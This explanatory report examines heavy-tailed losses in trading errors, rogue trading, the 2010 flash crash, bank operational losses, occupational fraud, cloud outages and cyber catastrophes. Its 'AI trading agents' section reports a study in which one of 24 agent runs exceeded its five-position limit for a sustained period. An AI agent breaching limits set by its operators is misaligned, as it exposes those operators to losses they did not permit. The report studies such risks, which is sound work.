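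The screen that the trader used to check the size was missing a price feed and used −1 as the price. It therefore displayed a value of minus 58 million, which looked right. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them with a click, and did. Several other controls could not be overridden in this way, and they stopped most of the order:

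| What stopped the orders | Value stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Hard limits in the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| Blocks on seven orders in the trading system | about $7 billion |
| Suspension of 242 orders during execution | $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | most of the remaining $26 billion |

The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice. The trader saw an unexpected and fast-growing position about ten minutes after the sales began, and cancelled the order a few minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Two monitoring teams did not warn the trader in time, and one of them e-mailed colleagues 20 minutes after the cancellation.

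The $48 million loss was about 3.4% of the value sold. At the same rate, selling the $189 billion that reached the algorithm would have cost $6.5 billion, and probably more, since larger sales depress prices further. A limit on the total value of an order, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013, would have prevented the loss. The same error could therefore have cost anything from zero to billions of dollars, so the distribution of losses from such errors depends as much on the controls as on the people who make the errors.

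The $48 million also excludes losses to others. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and anyone who sold at those prices may have lost money. The regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, more than the trading loss, though the Prudential Regulation Authority's share covered failings that went back to 2018.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice lists three earlier incidents at the same firm, which give a rare view of smaller errors. In May 2018, staff bought 2 million shares at any price and overlooked the matching sale, losing $2.7 million. In November 2020, a software update applied price limits to the wrong orders and caused a minor loss. In May 2021, a bug disabled a check for duplicate orders, and the firm generated more than a million orders for a single stock, about 600 per second. The notice gives no loss for that incident. The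 2022 loss was about 18 times the 2018 loss, the largest earlier loss for which the notice gives a figure. We would expect such a gap if losses were heavy-tailed, but four incidents cannot establish that they are, especially since the regulator selected them to illustrate weak controls.

### Barings and Société Générale

In unauthorized trading, someone conceals the growing position, which removes the usual check on its size. Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the British bank Barings, was allowed only to exploit small price differences between two exchanges. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid the losses in secret accounts. According to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, the losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million by late February 1995.

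The loss therefore doubled about every three and a half months in 1994, and about once a month in early 1995. This resembles the doubling fault described earlier, in which growth that stops at a random moment of discovery produces a power law, but Leeson's losses did not grow steadily. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official inquiry, he had recovered the year's losses at one point in early February. A quarter of the eventual loss then came on a single day. He had also sold options that would pay out if the Japanese market became volatile, so a sharp fall caused losses on both the options and his other positions. The total loss, including the cost of closing the positions, was £927 million, while Barings had capital of about £350 million. If Barings had discovered the losses two months earlier,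 it might have survived.

At the French bank Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel's hidden positions grew even faster. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, puts them at up to €15 million in 2005, €135 million in 2006 and €30 billion in October 2007. In January 2008 Kerviel built up a €49 billion position in stock index futures in less than three weeks. The bank discovered it on January 20 and lost €6.4 billion selling it over the next three days. Kerviel had hidden the risk by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset the real ones, then canceling them before anyone asked the supposed counterparty for confirmation.

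Kerviel's hidden trades had made a profit of €1.5 billion by the end of 2007, which reduced the final loss to €4.9 billion. He concealed most of this profit too, but his official results still rose, which increased the bonus he could expect. An analyst who looked only at his profits and losses for 2007 would have seen an unusually successful trader. His positions reached 240 times the desk's limit that year and would have been a better warning.

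The same is true of Knight and Citigroup. In each case, the loss was a modest percentage of the position, but the position was far larger than anyone had intended or permitted.

| Case | Intended or permitted | Actual position or sale | Loss | Loss as share of actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $2 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million | 7% |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $58 million | $1.4 billion | $48 million | 3% |
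| Société Générale, 2008 | €125 million | €49 billion | €6.4 billion | 13% |

If Kerviel had stayed within the desk's limit of €125 million, a 13% loss would have been about €16 million. The cubic law for prices therefore explains little about these cases. The distribution of unintended exposures matters more, and it depends on how fast a position can grow and how long it takes someone to notice.

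### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Large losses can also arise when every program works as designed. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied the event in *The Flash Crash*, using records of individual trades in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. They also quote at length from the official investigation.

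At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the investigators' account of the worst 14 seconds, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

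The selling was dangerous because its rate depended on trading volume. Volume normally indicates how much a market can absorb, but here much of it came from programs trading the same contracts back and forth. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program set to 9% of volume would try to sell nearly eight times as fast. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

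By then the fall had spread to individual shares. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels shortly before. Many came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which automatically attempt a sale once a price falls below a set level. These investors had used them to limit their losses, but the orders did not guarantee a sale price.

The original seller's share of the blame is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the seller's program was running. Those figures do not rule out the feedback, because the volume includes trades that the programs made with each other. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers ahead of slower traders. *Mini-Flash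 Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that other trades triggered 95% of the trading at the peak. By the same arithmetic as for forced liquidation, that would mean each trade with an outside cause led to about 20 trades, counting itself.

Smaller crashes of this kind are common in single stocks. They can begin with a human error or with an ordinary order that arrives when there are few offers to trade. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) cites evidence that high-frequency traders withdraw their offers around such events.

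The crash also suggests that a power law fitted to smaller price moves may not hold for the largest ones. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014) fits power laws to runs of falling or rising prices within a day. The two rebounds in Nasdaq futures just after the crash were so large that they appear to be outliers even from a power law. Such outliers are called "dragon-kings", and they suggest a different mechanism from the one behind smaller events. If feedback among programs begins only above a certain size of disturbance, even a correct power law for ordinary days will underestimate losses on the worst days.

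### AI trading agents

Leeson increased his bets after losing, and AI trading agents might do the same. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) tested this in 24 runs. When opening a position, each agent declared a stop, the most it was prepared to lose on that trade. The agents did not set larger stops after one loss or two losses in a row than after a win, and they did not trade more often after losing.

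Of all the money lost, 97.5% was within the declared stops. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the stop. The agent kept to the limit of five open positions in 23 of the 24 runs and exceeded it for a sustained period in the other.

These results are encouraging about ordinary behavior, but 24 runs are too few to learn much about the tail. If the runs were independent, one breach in 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 21%. The 1.5% figure measures how often losses went well past the stop, but not how far past it the worst could go. That depends partly on the market, since a price can jump straight past a stop, as small investors found in 2010. The study recommends publishing the full distribution of losses and examining each run separately, because an average would hide the run that broke the limit.

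An agent could also pass all these tests and still cause a loss like Knight's. That loss came from a fault in the software between the decision and the market, not from anyone deciding to take more risk. Testing only an agent's decisions would not have found the fault.

### Fitting a tail to famous errors

No one appears to have published a fit of a distribution to losses from rogue trading or trading errors alone. Researchers usually combine them with other operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), for example, cites Barings and Société Générale but fits a generalized Pareto distribution to large operational losses of many kinds. Jordan and Rosengren counted more than 100 losses above $100 million at financial institutions, but these included accounting scandals and insider fraud as well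 as rogue trading.

Banks' loss categories do not neatly isolate trading errors either. The Basel rules sort losses by business line, such as trading and sales, and by type of event. *How to spot outliers* (2026) studies failures of execution and process management within trading and sales, the combination closest to trading errors. Its leading example is JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss of 2012, which it attributes to failures in the systems that calculated risk. Others might classify that loss as a bad investment. This classification matters because one such loss can determine the estimated tail in a small sample.

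A tail fitted to the famous cases would mean little, because they are famous largely for the size of their losses. In dollars at the exchange rates of the time, Citigroup lost $48 million, Knight $460 million, Barings about $1.5 billion and Société Générale about $7 billion. With the smallest loss as the threshold, the Hill estimator gives α ≈ 0.3, which implies an infinite mean. But if the chance that a loss becomes famous rises in proportion to its size, a true α of 1.3, which implies a finite mean, would also appear as 0.3.

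Professional databases reduce this problem but don't remove it. *An Extreme Value Approach for Modeling Operational Risk Losses Depending on Covariates* warns of reporting bias in all data sets on operational risk, because banks began to collect the data systematically only fairly recently. Data on unauthorized trades have a further bias, because a trade that ends in a profit may never be discovered. Kerviel held positions of up to €30 billion in 2007, but if he had stopped at the end of that year, there would have been no loss to record.

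Price data do not have this defect, because exchanges record quiet periods as fully as crashes, so the tail index of about 3 for stock returns is much better supported than any figure for trading errors. A comparable record of errors would have to include every mistaken order, even those that a control blocked, that a trader canceled in time or that happened to make money.

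## Operational losses and fraud in organizations

Large US banks record their mistaken actions more completely than most industries do, though no industry records all of them. Regulators require these banks to report every operational loss above a minimum size, including those that never reached the news. Some of these losses came from employees whose individual actions nobody approved in advance, and others from decisions by senior managers.

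### What US banks report

*Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) analyzes 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2001 and 2016. The losses totaled about $269 billion, an average of roughly $900,000. Curti and colleagues attribute a large proportion of the total to a few "catastrophic" events.

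Quarterly losses were also skewed. The average loss per bank was $200 million, while the median was $12 million. Much of that gap reflects differences in size, since the banks' assets ranged from $50 billion to $2.5 trillion. But even relative to assets, the average quarterly loss was nearly four times the median, and more than 75% of quarterly losses were below average.

In the median quarter, a bank's average loss per event was $167,000, less than a fifth of the overall average of $900,000. The largest banks have more and larger losses, which explains part of the difference. The rest fits the pattern described earlier, in which most samples contain too few huge losses and so understate the mean.

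Losses also grow faster than bank assets. A 1% increase in assets is associated with an increase of about 1.2% in losses, so a bank with ten times the assets would lose about 14 times as much. Curti and colleagues attribute this partly to complexity, because banks with more subsidiaries and more kinds of business lost more per dollar of assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025) gives a more recent total of nearly $450 billion in operational losses between 2000 and 2023 for the banks in its stress test. The document describes the model that the US central bank proposed for its 2026 test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The shares below cover the years through 2022.

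| Type of event | Share of losses |
| --- | --- |
| Clients, products and business practices | 72.5% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 14.8% |
| External fraud | 4.9% |
| Employment practices and worker safety | 3.0% |
| Internal fraud | 2.3% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1.3% |
| Damage to physical assets | 1.2% |

The first category covers failures to meet obligations to clients and flaws in product design. Banks often record lawsuits and settlements there, including many from the 2008 financial crisis. In one settlement, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to pay a total of about $25 billion over abuses in foreclosing on homes whose owners had fallen behind on their loans.

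The 1.3% for system failures does not measure how much software contributed to the losses. If a faulty program charges customers the wrong fees, a bank might record the refunds as a process failure and a later settlement under clients and products. The categories also don't show whether anyone approved the actions that caused a loss. Researchers therefore can't use these categories to estimate a separate tail for losses from autonomous economic actions.

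Trading accounts for a fairly small part of total operational losses. *Operational Loss Recoveries and the Macroeconomic Environment* (Frame, Lazaryan and colleagues, 2022) covers 709,546 losses of at least $10,000 at 35 of these large companies between 2005 and 2019. Retail banking accounted for 56% of the money lost, and trading and sales for 13%.

### How the Federal Reserve models the tail

To forecast each bank's losses, the Federal Reserve first divides every past loss by the bank's assets at the time. Within each type of event, it treats the largest 1% of these ratios as the tail and the rest as the body. Losses in the body are frequent enough for a bank's own records to be reliable, so the forecast is simply their average number times their average size. For the tail, the Federal Reserve runs a simulation:

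1. Estimate how many tail losses to expect in nine quarters, by averaging the bank's own past rate with a rate based on all the banks' records and this bank's size.
2. Draw the number of losses from a Poisson distribution with that mean. (The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant rate.)
3. Draw that many ratios at random from the tail losses of all the banks, multiply each by the bank's current assets, and add up the results.
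4. Repeat this 250,000 times and take the 93rd percentile of the totals.

An outcome at or above the 93rd percentile occurs about once in 15 tries. The Federal Reserve chose this percentile because four severe recessions occurred in the 60 years to 2015.

The Federal Reserve also tried drawing losses from a fitted lognormal or Pareto distribution. Unlike the method it chose, these distributions can produce a single loss that is larger, relative to assets, than any on record. It rejected them because it wants stable forecasts, and a few new large losses could change the fitted parameters enough to make the forecasts vary too much from year to year.

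That is a practical reason, not evidence against a power law. A power law with a low α should produce unstable estimates, because the few largest losses determine the fit.

Reusing past losses misses more of the long-run cost when α is lower. Suppose a data set contains 300,000 losses from a Pareto distribution. Losses larger than the typical maximum of such a data set contribute only 1.3% of the long-run cost if α is 1.5, but about 31% if α is 1.1. The omission matters less for a one-in-15 outcome than for a rarer one. A firm that worries about ruin has to consider rarer losses. If α is 1.5, a one-in-1,000 loss is about 16 times as large as a one-in-15 loss.

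The Federal Reserve rejected two other models. One predicted losses from unemployment, house prices and other economic conditions. It depended heavily on a few large losses, and the estimated effect of the economy shrank considerably when the statisticians used methods that give outliers less weight. Curti and colleagues' finding that losses at the largest banks were especially high in recessions also warrants caution, because it could depend on a few events, many of them from 2008.

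The other rejected model tied a bank's losses to how much business it did in each area. But revenue fluctuated for reasons unrelated to operational risk, and many losses, including some of the largest, had little to do with the volume of business. The Federal Reserve gives rogue trading as an example. If AI agents resemble banks in this respect, the number of transactions an agent handles will be a poor guide to the size of its worst possible loss.

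### Estimates that imply an infinite mean

Twenty years earlier, regulators had expected banks to model the tail of their losses themselves. Under the Basel II rules, a bank could use its own model to estimate the annual operational loss that it would exceed only once in 1,000 years, then hold enough capital to cover that loss. Researchers therefore began to test which distributions could be used to make this estimate.

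Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, used more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported in a 2002 survey for the Basel Committee. He pooled the losses across banks, separated them into eight business lines, and found that the peaks-over-threshold method described the largest losses well. But in corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement, the estimated ξ was above 1, so α was below 1 and the mean was infinite. Cirillo and Taleb later made these means finite by assuming an upper bound on losses.

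Part of this result may come from pooling banks of different sizes. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues studied six banks from the same survey and fitted nine distributions to each bank's full range of recorded losses. The exponential failed at every bank when they combined all types of loss, and at two banks none of the distributions passed the test.

The results by type of event were more consistent. For clients, products and business practices, the fitted ξ was between 1.25 and 1.46 at the three banks with enough data, which corresponds to an α between 0.68 and 0.80. This category accounted for the most money lost in the US records and also had one of the heaviest tails in this survey. For employment practices and workplace safety, ξ was at most 0.50, which implies a finite mean.

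Still, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues did not believe the means were infinite, partly because the small-sample correction mentioned earlier brought ξ below 1 at all six banks. They had too few large losses to repeat this correction for each type of event, so the high values of ξ for client losses remain uncertain.

They also objected to the amount of capital that such a tail would require. They considered a bank with $100 billion in assets and 500 losses a year above $10,000. If ξ is 1, their simulation gives a one-in-1,000-year loss of $5 billion. The single-big-jump formula gives the same answer, because the chance that one of 500 losses exceeds x is about 500 × $10,000/x, which equals 1/1,000 when x is $5 billion. A $5 billion loss is 5% of the bank's assets, about as much capital as they assumed regulators would require for all the bank's risks combined.

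Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, found even more extreme results at seven US institutions. Some distributions that fitted the data well gave capital estimates above 100% of a bank's assets. The peaks-over-threshold method fitted the data at most of the banks but gave reasonable capital estimates at only two of the seven.

Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, which stretches a normally distributed variable Z. The parameter g adds skew, and h makes the tail heavier. The distribution fitted the data from all seven institutions and gave a median capital requirement of 0.79% of assets. Its tail is still heavy when h is positive. For large Z, the loss grows roughly as e^(hZ²/2), while the chance of exceeding Z falls roughly as e^(−Z²/2), so the result is close to a power law with α = 1/h.

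Dutta and Perry counted a capital estimate as meaningful only if it was below 3% of assets. Like de Fontnouvelle and colleagues' comparison with existing capital, this test favors models that agree with what bankers already believe. The loss data cannot show which models are right either. Even the records that Curti and colleagues used cover only about 336 bank-years. If those years were independent, there would be about a 29% chance that they include a one-in-1,000-year loss.

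The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms replaced the banks' own models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and, in most cases, its past losses. The models had become very complex, and their results were hard to compare between banks.

These objections cast more doubt on any particular value of the tail index α than on the conclusion that the tail is very heavy. The most defensible estimate of α is somewhat above 1 for banks' losses as a whole, and a value below 1 remains possible for client losses.

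### Fraud by employees and managers

The bank data come from very large organizations. For smaller ones, a useful source is the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members about occupational fraud, the misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, the mean was $1,457,000, and 20% of the cases cost at least $1 million.

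A mean loss 14 times the median suggests a very wide distribution. For a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), so a ratio of 14 gives σ ≈ 2.3. With this σ, about 16% of cases would exceed $1 million, somewhat fewer than the actual 20%, and the costliest 1% of cases would account for about half of all the money lost.

However, the ACFE calculated the published mean after replacing every loss in the top 2.5% with the loss at the 97.5th percentile and raising every loss in the bottom 2.5% to the 2.5th percentile. It did this partly so that nobody could identify the largest cases. After this clipping, a lognormal with σ = 2.3 would have a mean of only $774,000. Reproducing the published mean requires a σ of about 2.7.

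| | ACFE | Lognormal, σ = 2.3 | Lognormal, σ = 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25th percentile | $22,000 | $22,000 | $17,000 |
| 75th percentile | $600,000 | $491,000 | $643,000 |
| Cases above $1 million | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Mean after clipping | $1.46 million | $0.77 million | $1.43 million |
| Mean without clipping | – | $1.46 million | $3.98 million |
| Share of losses in the top 1% of cases | – | 49% | 65% |

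The wider lognormal correctly predicts the share of cases above $1 million, even though σ was chosen without using that figure. It fits the 25th percentile less well. If this distribution is roughly right, the true mean is close to $4 million, and the largest 1% of cases account for about two-thirds of total losses.

This check can't distinguish a lognormal tail from a power law, because the clipping hides the largest losses, where the two differ. In the lognormal with σ = 2.7, the top 2.5% begins at about $21 million. If a Pareto tail replaced the lognormal above that point, the median, the quartiles, the share above $1 million and the clipped mean would all stay the same. But the true mean would be $2.5 million for α = 1.5, $6.6 million for α = 1.1, and infinite for α of 1 or less.

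The ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest fraud that he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the median of $104,000 is probably well above the median for all the frauds that examiners see. If an examiner handled ten comparable cases, the largest would typically be at about the 93rd percentile of such cases. This selection need not change the tail index α, though. The largest of ten losses is about ten times as likely as a single loss to exceed any very high level, and multiplying the tail probabilities by a constant leaves α unchanged.

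The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or solved, because it only included cases where the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. For the 6% of cases that involved false financial statements, the survey recorded the size of the misstatement instead of the money lost. The median misstatement was $1 million, so these cases add to the upper end of the distribution.

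Victim size, measured by number of employees, explains little of the spread in losses. The median loss was $126,000 at organizations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. Small organizations therefore face frauds about as large as big ones do, but have far less money to absorb them.

### Losses that build up before discovery

Many of these frauds consisted of repeated small thefts, such as padded expense claims or false invoices. The longer a fraud continued, the more it cost:

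| Time until detection | Median loss |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months or less | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | $1,115,000 |

For frauds lasting up to five years, dividing the median loss in each duration range by the range's midpoint gives between $8,000 and $15,000 a month, and this rate doesn't rise steadily with duration. Losses from typical frauds therefore grow roughly in proportion to time, unlike Leeson's losses at Barings or those from the doubling fault described earlier.

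Steady growth alone would not produce a heavy tail. If every fraud cost the same amount per month and had the same monthly chance of discovery, losses per fraud would be roughly exponentially distributed. With σ = 2.7, differences between the medians of the eight duration groups account for only about an eighth of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, and the rest is among frauds that lasted about equally long.

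Much of the remaining variation in losses seems to depend on how much a person can take each month. Frauds by ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 and lasted 8 months, while those by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months. Per month, owners and executives took more than three times as much. Collusion had a similar effect. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person, although both typically lasted 12 months.

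These comparisons do not isolate the effect of authority or of slow detection. An executive may have both access to more money and more power to prevent an investigation, so the longest frauds may also be the ones with the highest monthly losses. Comparisons of detection methods have the same problem, because some frauds are easier to find by monitoring than others. This may partly explain why the ACFE reports that organizations that actively look for fraud can find it up to four times faster than those that learn of it from the police, by accident or through a confession.

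Banks' losses from misconduct toward clients can build up in the same way. At Wells Fargo, employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized. No single account could have cost the bank much, but penalties and settlements for this and other abuses ran into billions of dollars. Critics blamed the bank's aggressive sales targets, which gave employees a reason to keep opening unauthorized accounts.

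Frame and colleagues measured how long such losses take to appear in the records. On average, banks discovered an operational loss one quarter after it occurred. Losses from clients, products and business practices took 2.5 quarters to discover and another 4.4 quarters to enter the accounts. External fraud took less than one quarter to discover. A new activity can therefore look safe for more than a year while its costliest type of loss is still accumulating or unsettled.

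Banks recover little of their operational losses. The average recovery rate, excluding insurance, was 7.6%. Only 3.4% of events involving clients and products led to any recovery, compared with 18.1% of external frauds.

The Federal Reserve treats a lawsuit as a single event even if the bank pays in installments over several years. Counting an agent's losses by episode likewise better measures what a fault cost, but logging each small error separately could reveal the fault much earlier.

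Small losses are worth recording even though they add little to the total. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 stress test, losses below $20,000 made up about 2% of projected operational losses. When participants in the discussion of the study by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues considered raising the reporting threshold to save money, Ken Abbott objected that small losses can reveal a faulty process that might cause a very large loss in other circumstances.

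## Software outages and cyber incidents

System failures account for only 1.3% of the operational losses that large US banks report, but each bank records only its own losses, and the same outage may have stopped thousands of other firms. An outage can be measured by how long it lasts, how many people or firms it reaches, or how much it costs, and it can be extreme on one measure and ordinary on another. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) mentions a power failure at a Google data center that cut internet traffic by 40%, but only for five minutes. *Tokio Marine HCC flags 2025's biggest cyber losses* (Recamara) reports that a ransomware attack on a single retailer, Marks & Spencer, cost an estimated £300 million.

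The three measures can also have different tails. Suppose the cost of an outage is its duration times the number of victims times the hourly loss per victim. If these factors are independent, the cost is as heavy-tailed as the heaviest-tailed factor, just as trading losses are as heavy-tailed as position sizes when position sizes vary more than prices.

### How long outages last

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compiles outage data from 2007 to 2024, using the status pages where cloud and web companies report their own failures, websites where users report problems, and the number of players connected to online games. These sources often differ. When GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, failed on July 13, 2020, its engineers began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC. Users reported nothing at first, because it was early morning in Europe and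 late evening in the United States. An analyst relying on user reports would therefore record a shorter outage.

Talluri and colleagues compared these outages with an archive of computer failures from 20 years ago. The median web service outage lasts as long as the median failure in the archive according to user reports, and about five times as long according to the companies. But the 95th percentile is four to ten times shorter. Some of these differences may arise because the archive mostly covers hardware and workstations.

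They did not use the 99th percentile because each service had at most a few hundred failures, and with 200 failures only two lie above it. The far tail is therefore unknown. If durations are lognormal and the median is unchanged, a 95th percentile four times shorter implies a 99.9th percentile about 13 times shorter. But operators may have become better at fixing familiar kinds of severe failure, in which case the longest outages could be as long as ever.

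Dunne and Malone (2017), in *Obscured by the cloud*, fitted distributions to data on 331 outages of one company's cloud system in 2015 and 2016. A lognormal distribution fitted the repair times best. Their fitted parameters imply a median repair time of about 98 minutes, with 5% of repairs taking more than 14 hours and 1% more than 33 hours.

However, the evidence for a lognormal over a power law is weak. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the exponential but not the lognormal (p = 0.90), the log-logistic (p = 0.53) or the Pareto (p = 0.15), and the last two have power-law tails. All the p-values are probably too high, because the test treats the fitted parameters as if Dunne and Malone had known them in advance.

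They also studied the gaps between outages, which would be exponentially distributed if outages were independent and occurred at a constant rate, as the Federal Reserve assumes for banks' tail losses. The test rejected that distribution too. About 7.9% of outages began while engineers were still repairing another one, compared with 3.0% in a simulation with exponential gaps and repair times, and 5.7% in a simulation with better-fitting distributions but still independent outages. Bad months are therefore more common than you would expect from the average rate, even if no single outage is unusually long.

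Outages that reach the news last longer. Gunawi and colleagues gathered 597 of them at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. When they grouped the outages by cause, the median duration ranged from 1.5 to 24 hours, and almost every cause produced at least one outage of more than 50 hours. Under Dunne and Malone's lognormal, only about one outage in 240 would last that long. Part of the difference arises because journalists seldom cover short outages that few people notice. But durations also vary widely within each cause, which suggests that knowing what failed is not enough to predict how long the repair will take.

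Services that run AI models appear to take longer to repair than other cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and 2024. Incidents involving generative AI took 72% longer on average to bring under control. People, not automatic monitors, first noticed 38% of them, compared with 14% for other services.

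*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzed 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's systems for running AI models. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. These figures do not describe the tail, because the paper deliberately reports the 50th and 75th percentiles instead of extreme cases, and all 156 incidents had a severity of 2 or 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most critical.

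### How far they spread

An outage's duration is a poor guide to how many people it affects. Talluri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 between duration and severity, which they measured by the number of user reports or the drop in players. They found no correlation in the companies' own reports.

Cloud companies limit how far a failure spreads by running copies of their services in separate regions, so that a fire or a broken switch in one region does not affect the others. This works only if the copies fail independently. Talluri and colleagues read one year of failure reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, nearly half of which listed no cause. Configuration errors were the leading cause in the rest, by a wide margin for outages in several regions. An operator can send the same wrong setting to every region at once, and the spare copies then fail along with the originals.

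Gunawi and colleagues found similar problems with software bugs, because backup machines usually run the same code as the machines they replace. Outages also spread between companies because many online services run on another firm's cloud. One failure at Microsoft Azure disrupted 52 other services.

Automatic recovery can make an outage worse. In one case, a configuration error caused client programs to send too many queries to a database. The queries overloaded the database, so the programs kept retrying. Forced liquidation in financial markets involves the same kind of feedback.

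In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the largest outages on record by sending a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had disabled 8.5 million machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's update system delivered the file to each computer, so it did not need to spread between them like a virus.

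Estimates of the cost differ widely. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. A catalogue of cyber catastrophes by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, which Henderson and colleagues use, puts the total at $1.7 billion. By that estimate, the average loss was only about $200 per machine, and the total was large because so many machines failed.

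The AI incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied were better contained. About 96% affected a single endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. But many customers and AI agents may depend on a popular endpoint at the same time.

### Cyber catastrophes in insurance claims

Johansmeyer's catalogue lists 24 events in about 30 years that each cost at least $800 million. Only six occurred in the last decade, far too few to test for a power law. Henderson and colleagues therefore looked for smaller events of the same kind, in which one cause harmed at least two organizations. They assume that small and large events come from the same distribution, which would let them infer the shape of the tail from the small ones.

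The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 as isolated or part of a wider event, based on each claim's description, and to name the events. This produced more than 150 events with over 5,000 claims. The researchers then checked 600 claims by hand and found four errors among the 300 assigned to wider events and none among the 300 classed as isolated.

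Henderson and colleagues measured the size of an event by the number of organizations that filed a claim, because the claims did not show each event's total cost and some were still open. They gave more weight to years with fewer claims overall.

As a check, they looked for the four events from those years that also appear in Johansmeyer's catalogue. The 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, ranked first by weighted count. An attack on the US payment processor Change Healthcare ranked second, CrowdStrike ranked third, and a cyberattack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh. The count separates catastrophes from most smaller events, but it does not rank them by cost. MOVEit had more victims than CrowdStrike but cost less, about $1 billion compared with $1.7 billion.

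Henderson and colleagues then applied the Clauset procedure. The best-fitting power law had a density exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to a tail index α of 0.74. The p-value was 0.524, so the procedure did not reject the power law.

That is only weak support in a sample of this size. Henderson and colleagues also compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law with an exponential cutoff, which makes very large events much rarer. They repeated the comparison on 10,000 random samples of their data. Both alternatives fitted slightly better on average, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

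They used the fitted power laws to calculate how often larger events should occur. The last column below shows the result if α is exactly 0.74 and an event the size of MOVEit occurs every 4.2 years.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average years between events | Standard deviation | Years if α = 0.74 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same size | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 | 23 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 | 127 |
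| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 | 250 |

For every size except the first, the standard deviation exceeds the average. The averages are also misleadingly long because a few of the 10,000 samples give a fairly light tail, under which an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would take thousands of years to occur. The chance of such an event within 30 years is about 21% with α = 0.74, compared with 14% at a rate of one event every 206 years.

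Henderson and colleagues convert these sizes to dollars by assuming that cost grows in proportion to the number of victims. They estimate that the event expected once every 206 years would cost $100 billion to $250 billion. They reach their central figure of $200 billion by assuming that MOVEit cost $2 billion, which is Johansmeyer's highest estimate for any event of those years, rounded up.

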